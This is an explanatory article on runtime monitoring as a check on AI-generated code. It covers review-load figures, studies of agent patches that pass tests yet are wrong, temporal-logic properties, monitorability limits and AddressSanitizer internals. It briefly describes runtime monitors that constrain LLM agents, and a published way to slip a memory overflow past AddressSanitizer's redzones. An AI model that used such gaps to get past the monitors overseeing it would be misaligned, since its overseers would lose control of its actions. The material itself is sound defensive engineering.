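# Runtime monitoring of AI-generated code: what it catches, what it costs, and why failures must be known in advance

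## What runtime monitoring is and why it is proposed for AI-generated code

Runtime monitoring means adding checks to a program and observing it while it runs, so that errors are detected, or stop the program, as they happen. Researchers also call it runtime verification, a name that dates from a 2001 workshop. Some of the early tools came from NASA's Ames Research Center, where Klaus Havelund and Grigore Rosu wanted stricter checks on software for spacecraft and rovers. The technique is much older than coding agents, the programs in which a language model reads a code base, edits files and runs commands. Engineers now propose it as a safeguard for the code these agents write, because the agents produce code faster than people can read it.

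### Checking before a program runs and while it runs

Most checking happens before release. In code review, a colleague reads a proposed change and looks for mistakes. In static analysis, a tool searches the source code for known kinds of error without running it. Testing runs the program on inputs that a developer chose and compares each result with an expected one. Formal proof establishes mathematically that a model of the program meets a stated requirement on every possible run. Such proofs typically assume that the model is complete and accurate (Ferrando, 2025, *Watchdogs and Oracles*), which is hard to achieve when the program's surroundings keep changing.

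Monitoring lacks this generality because it covers only the runs that actually take place, and often it can report a mistake only after the program has made it. But it checks the real program, running with real customers' data and the real versions of every other system the program depends on. In testing, a tester can pick an input and work out the right answer beforehand. A monitor has to check whatever inputs arrive in production, the live system that customers use, so it seldom has a right answer to compare the output with and has to rely on a condition that should hold for any input.

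*Instrumentation* is extra code, or a hook into the program, that makes the program's behaviour observable. One observed step, such as a function call, is an *event*, and the sequence of events in one run is a *trace*. A *property* is a precise statement about runs, such as "no refund exceeds the payment", and all of a program's properties together make up its *specification*. A *monitor* reads events from a running program and checks whether the run has violated a property. Some monitors read a saved log after the run instead, which puts less load on the running program but is too late to prevent violations. The extra time or memory that monitoring uses is its *overhead*. At an overhead of 2x, the program takes twice as long as it would without the checks.

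An *oracle* is whatever distinguishes a right result from a wrong one. It may be an assertion in a test, an older version of the program, a reference answer or a person. Every checker, even a human reviewer with only a vague idea of what the code should do, depends on an oracle. Every checker can also make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a fault it lets through. A *false alarm* is a correct behaviour, or a correct change to the code, that it flags.

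### A refund service with three defects

Suppose that an online shop asks a coding agent to write its refund service. The program takes a customer's request, looks up the payment, works out the amount including tax and sends the money back. The code reads well and passes its tests. It also contains three defects:

- Defect A: the service crashes when a field is missing from the request.
- Defect B: two partial refunds can add up to more than the customer paid.
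- Defect C: the service applies today's tax rate instead of the rate on the purchase date.

Defect A is loud. Defect B makes no noise, but it breaks a rule that someone could write down. Defect C looks normal.

### More code than people can review

A careful reader might find all three defects given enough time, but teams are short of time. Researchers at MIT and Wharton tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers from writing code to releasing software, using public data from the code-hosting site GitHub and internal Microsoft records. The latest AI coding tools raised the number of lines written by 741%, while software releases rose by 20%, Quartz (2026) reported. The increase in lines surely overstates the increase in useful output, because some code is longer than it needs to be. Even so, developers now write far more code for each release that reaches users.

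Some AI-generated code is waiting for review. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gathers several measurements of the review load. In 806 open-source projects that adopted the coding agent Cursor, the number of lines added rose by 281% in the first month, but the gain faded after two months. Telemetry from more than 10,000 developers showed that teams that had adopted AI heavily spent 91% more time reviewing each pull request (a proposed change that a developer submits for approval). One developer using an agent submitted as many pull requests to a project in three days as they had by hand in the previous three years.

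Automatic checking has also fallen behind. CircleCI, whose servers build and test code changes, analysed 28 million of its customers' workflows. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, workflow throughput rose by 59%, but the median team's throughput fell by 7% on the main branch, the shared copy of the code that includes accepted changes. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years.

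In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), 62% of technology leaders said their teams ship AI-generated code without checking each line by hand. New Relic sells monitoring software and benefits from this finding, but it is consistent with the pressure shown in the other measurements.

### Patches that pass their tests and are still wrong

Thin review matters more because code can pass its tests and still be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes plausible patches from correct ones. A patch, meaning a change to existing code, is *plausible* if it passes a given set of tests. It is *correct* only if it meets the requirement in every situation where the program has to work, and a finite set of tests covers only some of those situations. This problem predates language models. Early repair tools produced patches that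 passed their tests but broke the software, and so did novice programmers in an experiment the paper describes. One early test setup used the patched PHP interpreter to help judge its own patch.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the gap for coding agents, starting from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the tests that the project's developers added when they fixed it. The developers wrote those tests to confirm one particular fix and had no reason to check which other fixes would pass. Yu and colleagues used the language model GPT-5 to strengthen the tests.

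The model first wrote extra tests from the issue and the official fix, and loosened any that depended on incidental details of that fix, such as the wording of an error message. Program slicing, which traces the lines of code that affect or depend on a changed line, then identified relevant lines that no test had reached, and the model wrote tests for those too. Because a test can execute a faulty line without checking the result, Yu and colleagues also had the model produce altered versions of the official fix that contained subtle faults but still passed the original tests. Three language models voted on whether each variant concerned the issue and whether it was equivalent to the official fix. If a faulty variant passed the tests, the model wrote a new test to reject it. If an equivalent variant failed, the model loosened the test responsible. With this adversarial step, the new tests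 rejected at least one accepted patch on 251 tasks, up from 198 without it.

Yu and colleagues then ran the stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all by the top 30 agents on the benchmark's leaderboard. Of these, 2,184 (19.78%) failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

In one task from Django, a Python web framework, the fix had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches that did not convert the password to text passed. They fail when the configured password is a number. Most of the faults were less mechanical than a missing conversion. Of 100 rejected patches that two of the researchers examined by hand, 47 contained wrong logic and 35 handled the main case but neglected others.

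The figure of one fifth should be discounted somewhat, because tests derived from an official fix can demand more than the issue does. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 where their new tests had this flaw, and repaired them before reporting the result. Without those 53 tasks, the count is 1,683 patches, about 15%. Shen and colleagues used the released verdicts to calculate a rate of 18.6% for all 39 agents on record (2,682 of 14,446 patches). They also rechecked 90 of the Django patches against written rules. Eight of the 60 that the stronger tests had rejected were correct, and three of the 30 that the tests had accepted were wrong. Of the 55 patches judged wrong after the recheck, 32 had failed on behaviour that the issue may never have required. If all 32 are discounted and Django is typical, the figure falls from a fifth to less than a tenth. Even at that rate, a team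 that merges hundreds of changes a month would regularly merge defective ones.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had people judge the code instead of using stronger tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. They would have declined to merge roughly half of those that passed the tests. That estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' own strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged. Half is not the rate of broken code, because some rejections concerned style and the agents had a single attempt with no chance to respond to comments.

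These measurements describe agents from 2024 and 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the revised edition of a harder benchmark, reports that frontier systems now solve almost every task. Its makers first had to repair or retire 480 of the 731 tasks, partly because a task's grade might not reflect whether the solution was correct. Tests also still accept wrong patches. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (November 2026), a study of the tasks developers use to train coding agents, identified 484 patches that had passed but were wrong. The researchers built 493 additional tests, which rejected only 264 of these patches.

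Adding more tests does not close the gap. Wu and colleagues observe that stronger tests can also reject valid alternatives, and that a newly generated test may rest on the same misreading of the issue as the broken patch. For example, an agent that mistakenly applies today's tax rate to refunds will write a test for the refund service that checks for today's rate.

### Outages attributed to AI code

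Faults that get past both review and tests end up in production. Evidence on how often this happens comes mostly from surveys. Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, commissioned one that drew attention in October 2026. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that the research firm Coleman Parkes surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders in July and August, all at large US and UK companies with complex, mission-critical software. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organisation had suffered a production incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools in the previous six months. The leaders also said that their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code, and that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before the team fully understood it.

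A survey like this can show what engineering leaders believe about their own companies, but not that AI caused the outages. Somebody had to decide that an incident was "linked" to a tool, and the 81% is the share of organisations with at least one such incident, so a company with one brief outage counts as much as a company with fifty. The survey also doesn't compare AI code with code that people wrote. Large companies have production incidents in any half-year, and once most of their code comes from AI, most of their incidents will involve AI code even if it is no worse than what came before. The same objections apply to *The AI Coding Paradox*, a survey of 500 US engineers and engineering leaders by another vendor, Qodo, in which 89% of organisations had an AI-related incident.

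New Relic's study comes a little closer to comparing AI-generated code with human code. According to Help Net Security's summary, *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, leaders rate AI-generated code above their own staff's at review because it has a clean structure and few obvious bugs. Yet it causes nearly twice as many critical problems at run time as human code that colleagues have reviewed. The problems arise from edge cases, concurrent operations, outdated calls to other software and complicated changes of state. These are hard to spot by reading the source, but they show up in production data, for example as rising error rates between services. As a vendor, New Relic also has a clear interest in this finding. But the pattern agrees with the *SWE-ABS* result, where most of the hidden faults lay in logic and neglected cases, and it is the main argument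 for checking AI-written code while it runs.

### Three proposals

Engineers disagree about where the next check should go. Some propose treating the language model as a closed box and having runtime monitors enforce safety constraints on what the system does, as Ferrando argues for autonomous systems that contain a language model. Others propose putting code into service only with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. A third group proposes having a second language model judge every change and reject the broken ones before they join the main branch.

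## Writing a property that a monitor can check

A monitor can enforce a safety constraint only after someone has written it as a precise statement about events. Requirements usually start in plain language, and translating them into a formal notation is laborious and error-prone, as Ferrando notes in *Watchdogs and Oracles*. Defect B in the refund service shows where such mistakes arise, even though the concern behind it, that a customer might get back more money than they paid, is easy to state.

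### From a worry to a running check

The first step is to name the events, and this worry needs two. The event pay(p, a) means that a customer has paid amount a in payment p, and refund(p, a) means that the shop sends amount a back against that payment. Together, the events must cover every way money can leave the shop. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes the same difficulty with a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. A program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the rule has a gap unless the event covers them all. If the shop's support staff can issue refunds from an admin page that produces no refund event, the monitor will miss those refunds.

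An engineer also has to decide whether "refund" means an attempt or a completed transfer. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) draws this distinction for the actions of AI agents. If the monitor counts an attempt that the bank then rejects, the customer's second try sets off a false alarm. If it counts only completed transfers, it can report an overpayment only after the money has been sent. Ferrando solves this by checking each attempt against the actions completed so far. For refunds, this works only if the service handles the requests for each payment one at a time. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests for $60 from a $100 payment would both pass the check.

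The rule is that, at every point in a run, the refunds so far on each payment add up to no more than the amount paid. The exact wording matters because a programmer could read "No refund exceeds the payment" as a condition on each refund separately, which would allow two $60 refunds on a $100 payment.

The rule then becomes a state machine, which consists of a set of states and instructions for moving between them when an event arrives. For a single payment, the machine only has to remember the balance that the shop can still refund. It starts at zero and works as follows:

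- On a payment, set the balance to the amount paid.
- On a refund no larger than the balance, subtract the refund from the balance.
- On a refund larger than the balance, enter the violation state and stay there.

A diagram of this machine would need a separate state for every possible balance. For a $100 payment counted in cents, that means 10,001 states plus the violation state. Schneider avoids such diagrams by keeping the state in variables and writing each move as a condition followed by an update, as in the list above.

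| Step | Run that passes | Balance | Run that fails | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pay $100 | $100 | pay $100 | $100 |
| 2 | refund $60 | $40 | refund $60 | $40 |
| 3 | refund $40 | $0 | refund $60 | violation |

Both refunds in the failing run are smaller than the payment, and the second would be allowed without the first. The monitor can distinguish the runs only because it tracks the balance.

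The remaining choice is where the machine reads its events, which determines when it can report a violation. If it reads the refund event just before the service calls the payment provider, it reports early enough to block the transfer. The same machine would find the violation hours later if it read a log every night.

### Assertions, contracts, state machines and temporal logic

The simplest way to write a property is as an *assertion*, a condition on the program's values at one point in the code, such as "the amount is no larger than the payment". Programmers can write assertions in the language they already use. But an assertion can check only current values, so it can take earlier events into account only if the program stores them. An assertion could catch defect B if the service kept a correct total of earlier refunds, but a service that kept and used such a total would probably not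 have the defect.

Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties*, part of a guide to a specification language, gives an example of a sequence that breaks a rule even though each state in it is acceptable. The rule requires at least one particular server to stay online throughout. Two servers start online, the first goes offline and returns, and then the second goes offline. An assertion that some server is online holds in all four states, but neither server has stayed online the whole time.

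A *contract* attaches one condition to the start of a call and another to its end. For a refund, the precondition might be that the amount is no larger than the remaining balance, and the postcondition that the balance has fallen by exactly that amount. The postcondition would expose a service that sends the money but fails to record it. An assertion at a single point could catch this only with a saved copy of the old balance. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, call this guarantee partial correctness, meaning that if the precondition holds when the call starts and the call finishes, the postcondition holds at the end. If the call hangs, the postcondition is never checked. A contract also covers only one call at a time, so a rule such as "no refund after the customer has disputed the charge" needs state that is kept between calls.

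State machines supply that memory and suit rules about order. *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (Roşu and Chen, 2011) gives an example from Java, where a program uses an object called an iterator to step through a collection. Calling next() fetches an element, and calling hasnext() tests whether any are left. A program should call next() only after hasnext() has returned true. The machine for this rule starts in the state "unknown". It moves to "more" if hasnext() returns true and to "none" if it returns false. Calling next() in "more" returns the machine to "unknown", while calling it in either of the other states leads to an error.

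Roşu and Chen also write this rule as a regular expression, a pattern that matches the acceptable sequences of calls, and as a formula in temporal logic. But a machine with a fixed number of states cannot count without limit, so it cannot check that every lock a program acquires has a matching release when the locks nest to any depth. Checking this requires a context-free grammar, the kind of notation that describes balanced brackets.

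*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". The formula □p means that p holds at every step from now on, and ◇p means that p holds now or at some later step. ○p means that p holds at the next step, and p U q means that q holds eventually and p holds at every step before that. For a single refund, "the shop eventually pays every approved refund" becomes □(approved → ◇paid).

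Extended versions of the logic can express conditions on past events and set time limits. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) monitor a simulated AI agent that organises medical evacuations. One of their rules permits a launch only if the agent has obtained clearance and launch authority within a fixed period beforehand. For an urgent casualty, the casualty event must also have occurred within the past hour. They argue that almost every call the agent makes is acceptable on its own, and that the violations arise from the sequence of calls.

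Temporal logic is awkward for defect B, though, because basic LTL works with true-or-false statements and cannot add up amounts. The refund machine does this with one subtraction. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (Shen, Yaseen and colleagues, 2025) presents PyMOP, a monitoring tool for Python that accepts five notations, since no single one suits every rule. Language models can help with the translation. Ferrando's *Watchdogs and Oracles* describes work by Cohen and Peled that produced monitors from plain English through repeated prompting and checking, but warns that a subtle flaw in a model-written property can undermine the guarantee the property was supposed to provide.

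### Keeping two orders apart

The refund machine follows a single payment, while a real shop handles many at once and their events arrive mixed together. Suppose that customers A and B each pay $100, and that the monitor reads this trace:

pay(A, $100), pay(B, $100), refund(A, $60), refund(B, $60), refund(A, $60)

A has received $120 in refunds for a payment of $100, and B's refund is correct. Suppose a naive monitor ignores the identifiers and sends every event to one machine. B's payment resets the balance to $100, A's first refund lowers it to $40, and B's refund then triggers a false alarm. Changing the machine to add payments together removes the false alarm, but the monitor then misses the overpayment to A because the shop has refunded only $180 of the $200 it received.

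Roşu and Chen's solution, *trace slicing*, divides the trace by the objects its events concern. The monitor copies each event into the slices where it belongs, drops the identifiers, and runs a separate copy of the machine on each slice. The slice for A is then "pay $100, refund $60, refund $60", which ends in a violation. The slice for B is "pay $100, refund $60", which passes.

Slicing becomes harder when a rule concerns several kinds of object. Roşu and Chen consider the rule that a program must not change a collection while it is still stepping through it with an iterator. Creating an iterator is an event that names both the collection and the iterator, fetching an element names only the iterator, and updating the collection names only the collection. The slice for a particular pair contains every event that names one or both members of the pair and no other object. Take a trace in which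 two iterators, i1 and i2, work on the same collection c:

create(c, i1), next(i1), create(c, i2), update(c), next(i1)

The slice for c and i1 is "create, next, update, next", which breaks the rule. The slice for c and i2 is "create, update", which is harmless. The update belongs to both slices, just as a freeze on a customer's account in the refund service would belong to the slices of all that customer's payments.

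An engineer can also slice by the wrong object. For example, a customer might pay for an order with both a gift card and a credit card, and the shop might correctly refund the whole order to the credit card. A monitor that slices by payment would then raise a false alarm, but one that slices by order would not.

Slicing doesn't help if the events lack the necessary identifier. Ferrando's *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* gives a general test. Let obs(t) be what the monitor receives from a trace t, and let b(t) be the answer that the property requires. An exact monitor exists only if any two possible traces with obs(t) = obs(t′) also have b(t) = b(t′). If refund events carry no payment number, two $60 refunds on payment A look the same as one on A and one on B, so any monitor will give the wrong answer in one of the two cases. Ferrando points out that with an AI agent, approval for one task could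 pass as approval for another.

### Safety, liveness and the limits of a finite trace

Some rules are beyond any monitor, even with complete events and a careful formula, because the monitor has only the part of the run that has happened so far. Alpern and Schneider supplied the standard definitions. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state forever, and a property P as a set of such sequences. Informally, a *safety* property requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness* property that something good eventually happens. Formally:

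- P is a safety property if every execution that violates P has a finite beginning α such that αβ violates P for every infinite continuation β.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some infinite continuation β such that αβ satisfies P.

The rule against refunding too much is a safety property. If the shop refunds $120 on a $100 payment, it breaks the rule at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "The shop eventually pays every approved refund" is a liveness property. No finite run can refute it, because the shop could still pay later, however long the customer has already waited.

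Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every execution except those in S but not in P. An execution belongs to both S and L exactly when it belongs to P. L is also a liveness property. If some finite beginning had no continuation in L, all its continuations would lie in S and outside P, and removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P. That contradicts the choice of S. The rule "the shop pays every approved refund exactly once" splits into a safety property that forbids paying a refund twice and a liveness property that requires paying it eventually. A monitor can detect violations of the safety property but never of the liveness property.

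A monitor therefore needs a third verdict besides "true" and "false". *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes a scheme in which the monitor reports "false" if every possible continuation of the trace violates the property, "true" if every continuation satisfies it, and "?" otherwise. A verdict of "true" or "false" is final. For the refund rule, the monitor can report "false", but it cannot report "true" as long as another refund could follow, so months without an alarm mean only that it has found no violation so far.

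A finite run can confirm some liveness properties. For example, "this refund eventually arrives" is confirmed when the refund arrives. But no finite run can confirm or refute □(request → ◇acknowledgement), the rule that every request is eventually acknowledged, as Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) show in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*. After any finite trace, the run could continue with only requests, which violates the rule, or with only acknowledgements, which satisfies it, so the monitor always outputs "?". *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) states that most liveness properties cannot be monitored, because they may have no finite trace that would settle them either way.

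Researchers disagree about which properties count as *monitorable*. Amjad and colleagues compare the main definitions and rank them, with computer-checked proofs. The most permissive requires only that at least one finite trace leads to a definite verdict. A stricter one, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, requires that a definite verdict remain possible after every finite trace. The property "*b* holds at the second step, or *a* keeps recurring forever" satisfies only the permissive definition, because the verdict is "true" if *b* holds at the second step, but otherwise the monitor can never reach one.

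All safety properties satisfy the stricter definition, as do all *co-safety* properties, for which a finite trace is enough to confirm any satisfying run. A few other properties also satisfy it, such as Bollig's example "p happens eventually, or r holds at every step". The stricter definition guarantees only that a verdict stays possible, so a monitor may output "?" for the whole of a run that never breaks a safety property. An older convention, which *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) calls the classic one, is more useful for catching defects. Under this convention, a property is monitorable if a finite trace is enough to identify any failure, which makes it a safety property.

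Schneider asked which rules can be enforced by a monitor that can only stop the program before a violation. Such a monitor evaluates each run separately. It must reject a bad run within a finite time, and it cannot allow a violation that later events might correct, because the program might end first. Schneider showed that any rule enforceable under these conditions is a safety property. In one of his examples, a seller who has taken a customer's payment is allowed only to provide the service. The monitor can prevent any other action, but the seller can still stop and keep the money.

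### Turning "eventually" into a deadline

Adding a deadline removes much of this difficulty. "The shop pays every approved refund within five days" is a safety property, because if a refund is still unpaid when the fifth day ends, no later payment can undo the violation. Schneider describes the same step for computer security, where the requirement that no user is denied a resource forever becomes a safety property once it includes a maximum waiting time.

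The new rule is stricter than the old one, because a refund that arrives on the sixth day breaks it even though the customer got the money. Someone has to choose the deadline, and a longer one causes fewer false alarms but later reports.

A deadline monitor also needs a clock. The usual machine changes state only when an event arrives, and no event arrives when a deadline is missed. Bollig gives the example of a system that either produces an error event within the first unit of time or produces no event until time 100. A monitor driven by events cannot report at time 1 that no error has occurred, so Bollig concludes that such monitors may need timeouts. The refund monitor would start a timer when the shop approves a refund, cancel it when the money goes out, and raise an alarm if the timer expires. If the timer runs outside the refund service, a 30-second limit on answering each request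 also catches defect A, since the crashed service leaves the request unanswered.

Careless event handling can distort time limits. A single call often makes several facts true at once. For example, a refund might change the balance, close the order and notify the customer. Kekatos and colleagues warn that a monitor which reads these facts as separate steps stretches every time window by the number of extra steps, without any visible error. Discarding events has the opposite effect on a window that counts events. Ferrando notes that if a rule requires approval within the last six events, filtering out routine diagnostic events makes an old approval look recent.

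Detecting a missed deadline is also easier than preventing one. Schneider points out that stopping a program does not stop time, so a monitor that works by stopping programs cannot enforce a limit in seconds, even though that limit is a safety property. It can enforce a limit in program steps, because stopping the program also stops the count.

### Rules that compare several runs

A monitor that reads one run at a time cannot check secrecy, however long the run lasts. Suppose the shop keeps a private list of customers it suspects of fraud, and the service's replies must not reveal who is on it. A suspect asks for a refund and receives the reply "we will review your request". The reply leaks information only if a customer who is not on the list would receive a different reply to the same request, and that reply would appear in a different run.

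Researchers call rules of this kind *hyperproperties*. One of them, observational determinism, requires that any two runs with the same observable inputs also have the same observable outputs, as *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains. With π and π′ standing for runs of the system:

∀π ∀π′: in(π) = in(π′) → out(π) = out(π′)

Such rules also exist outside security. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* list a requirement that the average execution time be three seconds among the policies that a monitor cannot enforce if it checks each run separately.

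Schneider gives a further reason why stopping bad runs cannot guarantee secrecy. If every run of a system obeys a safety property, removing some runs cannot break that property, but it can break secrecy. Suppose a customer may get either an instant refund or a review, and the choice doesn't depend on whether they are on the list of suspects. The reply then reveals nothing about the list. If a monitor blocks instant refunds to suspects, an instant refund proves that the customer is not on the list.

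A monitor with access to many runs can do better. For example, two runs with equal inputs and different outputs prove a violation of observational determinism. But the monitor has to store earlier runs and compare each new one with them, so its memory use grows. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) reduces this burden by skipping redundant comparisons and storing the shared beginnings of runs only once.

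Other hyperproperties stay undecided even then. Consider the requirement that for every run with a suspect, there is a run with an ordinary customer that looks the same from outside. The monitor can report neither a violation nor success, because a missing match may still appear later, and even if every suspect's run has a match so far, the next one may not. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) addresses this by supplying extra knowledge in advance, in the form of a *generator*, a function in the specification that constructs possible runs for the monitor to use in its comparisons. If the generator produces every run that an ordinary customer could cause, and none of them matches the suspect's run, the monitor can report a violation without waiting. The generator may include runs that never occur in practice, but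 the monitor may then miss some violations. If the generator leaves out a run that can occur, the monitor may raise a false alarm.

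## Inserting the checks and paying for them

To check a property, the running program must produce the events the property refers to, and a monitor must read them. Both take time. Suppose a program runs for T seconds without monitoring and produces n events that each take c seconds to record and check. With monitoring it takes roughly T + nc seconds, so the slowdown factor is 1 + nc/T.

For the refund monitor, n is tiny because a payment causes only a few events. Memory checks run far more often. *PTSan* (Davis, Lahtinen and Gordon, 2026) reports 3.8 billion checks in a run of one small interpreter that lasted about two seconds. On an ARM processor, the checks increased the interpreter's running time by 534%.

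### Where a check can go

Where an engineer inserts a check determines which events it covers, what information about them is available to it, and how much overhead it adds to each one.

In the *source code*, a programmer can write the refund check next to the call that sends the money. Business rules fit naturally here because the program still has a payment number and an amount at that point. The checks add little overhead because the programmer adds only a few. But someone has to find every place that sends money, and the check does not cover libraries that the team uses without editing.

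A *compiler*, which translates source code into machine instructions, can add a check at every operation of a given kind without any change to the source. A *sanitizer* is a compiler tool that does this for one general class of error, such as invalid memory access. The compiler has the size and position of every variable, so it can leave gaps between variables and test whether an access falls into one. It can't add checks for rules about refunds, because it has no information about what a refund is. Sanitizers add a lot of overhead because the checked operations are so frequent, and they don't check libraries that were compiled without them.

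The *language runtime* is the software that supports a program as it runs, such as the Python interpreter. A monitoring tool can replace a Python function with a wrapper that reports the call and then runs the original, a technique called monkey patching. The wrapper receives the actual arguments and also covers calls from third-party libraries. Each monitored call requires at least one extra call. Anything the program does between monitored calls, such as working out the tax, produces no event.

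Tools such as Valgrind and Dr. Memory work on the finished binary, the machine code that the compiler produced. They add checks to a copy of the instructions and run that copy, so they need no source code and cover the libraries too. But the binary no longer contains the boundaries between most variables. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues (2012) wrote in *AddressSanitizer* that they knew of no binary tool that could find accesses past the end of a global variable, and that such tools could find hardly any for local variables. Translating instructions while the program runs is also slow. AddressSanitizer, which inserts its checks in the compiler, is about ten times as fast as AddrCheck, a Valgrind tool built on a similar principle.

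The *operating system* manages memory in fixed-size pages and can make a page inaccessible. Electric Fence and similar tools give each block of memory its own page and put an inaccessible page next to it, so the processor stops the program when an access crosses the boundary. Ordinary accesses need no extra instructions. But each allocation takes up at least a page and requires a call to the operating system, which makes these tools very slow for programs that allocate many small blocks. They can also miss small overflows, such as a read just past the end of a 5-byte block, because there may be a few unused bytes between the block and the inaccessible page. The operating system also handles every request to open a file or a network connection, but it cannot detect whether a network message contains a refund.

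Some Arm processors can do part of the checking in hardware. Their MTE feature stores a small tag in each pointer (a value that holds a memory address) and a matching tag for the memory it refers to. The processor compares the two at each access. With only 16 possible tags, an invalid access can have a one-in-sixteen chance of passing. On chips without MTE, software can compare the tags instead, but this adds 132–268% to the running time, according to measurements that Davis and colleagues cite.

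### How AddressSanitizer checks a memory access

A program written in C or C++ can write past the end of an array and overwrite whatever is stored there. Such errors can give an attacker control of the program. Memory errors account for about 70% of the high-severity bugs in the Chromium browser, and AddressSanitizer is the best-known tool for detecting them.

It keeps a map of the program's memory, called *shadow memory*, in which one byte describes a group of eight bytes. Blocks of memory normally start at an address divisible by eight, so the usable bytes in a group come first. Each shadow byte therefore needs only these values:

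- 0 means that the program may use all eight bytes.
- A number k from 1 to 7 means that it may use only the first k.
- A negative number means that it may use none of them. Different negative numbers distinguish freed memory from other forbidden areas, which makes the error report more informative.

To find the shadow byte for an address, AddressSanitizer calculates:

shadow address = (Addr >> 3) + Offset

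The operation ">> 3" divides the address by eight and drops the remainder. Offset is a constant that places the map in an unused part of the address space. On a typical 64-bit system, it is 2⁴⁴.

The compiler inserts a check before each access. For an access to eight bytes, the check reports an error unless the shadow byte is 0. For an access to one, two or four bytes, it reports an error if

k ≠ 0 and (Addr & 7) + size > k

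where k is the value of the shadow byte and "Addr & 7" is the position of the address within its group, from 0 to 7.

AddressSanitizer also puts forbidden areas called *redzones* around each object. Suppose a function has a 10-byte array *a* that starts at address 1000. The memory around it then looks like this:

| Addresses | Contents | Shadow bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 968–999 | redzone | negative |
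| 1000–1007 | a[0] to a[7] | 0 |
| 1008–1015 | a[8], a[9] and six bytes of redzone | 2 |
| 1016–1063 | redzone | negative |

The last element, a[9], is at address 1009, position 1 in its group. A one-byte write there gives 1 + 1 = 2, which is not greater than 2, so the write goes ahead. A one-byte write to a[10], just past the end, goes to address 1010. This gives 2 + 1 = 3, which is greater than 2, so AddressSanitizer stops the program and reports the faulty line.

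The redzone catches any overflow up to a[63], but a write further out may land inside another object. Serebryany and colleagues give the example of a different program, which allocates a 100-byte block *a* and a 1,000-byte block *b*, then writes to a[500]. If *b* starts 160 bytes after the start of *a*, the write changes b[340]. The shadow byte for that address is 0 because the program is allowed to use the memory, so the check passes and the program corrupts *b* without any report. Larger redzones make this less likely, but an overflow can skip past a redzone of any size.

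Attackers can exploit this gap in real software. In 2025, a critical flaw in the image-processing program ImageMagick let an attacker choose how far beyond a buffer the program would write. Davis and colleagues built an attack that directed the write into another live object. With modest adjustments for AddressSanitizer's memory layout, the attack also worked while AddressSanitizer was running.

AddressSanitizer can similarly miss uses of freed memory. When the program frees a block, AddressSanitizer marks it as forbidden and holds it in a *quarantine*, so that any use of an old pointer to the block triggers a report. The quarantine has a fixed size, so a program that frees one megabyte and then allocates and frees another 256 megabytes can push the first block out. A new object may then take its place, and using the old pointer triggers no report because the memory is valid again.

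### What memory checks cost

Each check adds a read from shadow memory, a comparison and a branch. The shadow bytes also compete with the program's own data for space in the processor cache, which slows other accesses (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *TECH-ASAN*). The map, the redzones and the quarantine all use extra memory.

The table shows measurements on SPEC CPU2006 and SPEC CPU 2017, two standard collections of compute-heavy programs. An added time of 100%, or 2x overhead, means a program takes twice as long to run.

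| Tool | Year | Benchmark | Time added | Memory used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | 2012 | SPEC CPU2006 | 73% | 3.4x |
| AddressSanitizer | 2025 | SPEC CPU2006 | 97.7% | – |
| Tech-ASan | 2025 | SPEC CPU2006 | 64.0% | same as AddressSanitizer |
| AddressSanitizer | 2026 | SPEC CPU 2017 | 117.4% | 3.33x |
| PTSan | 2026 | SPEC CPU 2017 | 57.2% | 1.014x |

Only results from the same year are comparable, because the machines and compiler settings differ between years. The 2012 figure also makes AddressSanitizer look better than it would in full use, because its developers switched off two features for the test. One was the quarantine, without which the tool misses more uses of freed memory, and the other was the recording of where the program allocated each block.

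Cao and colleagues' tool, Tech-ASan, avoids most reads from shadow memory. It fills redzones and freed blocks with a fixed "magic" value. When the program reads a location, the tool compares the result with the magic value and checks the shadow byte only if they match. Ordinary data rarely matches, so this slower check seldom runs. Tech-ASan was still slower than AddressSanitizer on the benchmark's compiler program, which allocates and frees memory constantly, because it had to write the magic value so often.

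PTSan closes the gap that the ImageMagick attack used. It stores an object number in 16 spare bits of each pointer and keeps each object's start and length in a small table. Before an access, PTSan checks that the whole access lies within the pointer's object, so a pointer to *a* cannot be used to reach *b*, however large the offset. In an independent set of test programs, PTSan detected all 126 cases of access to the wrong object but missed all 42 cases of access to the wrong field within the right object.

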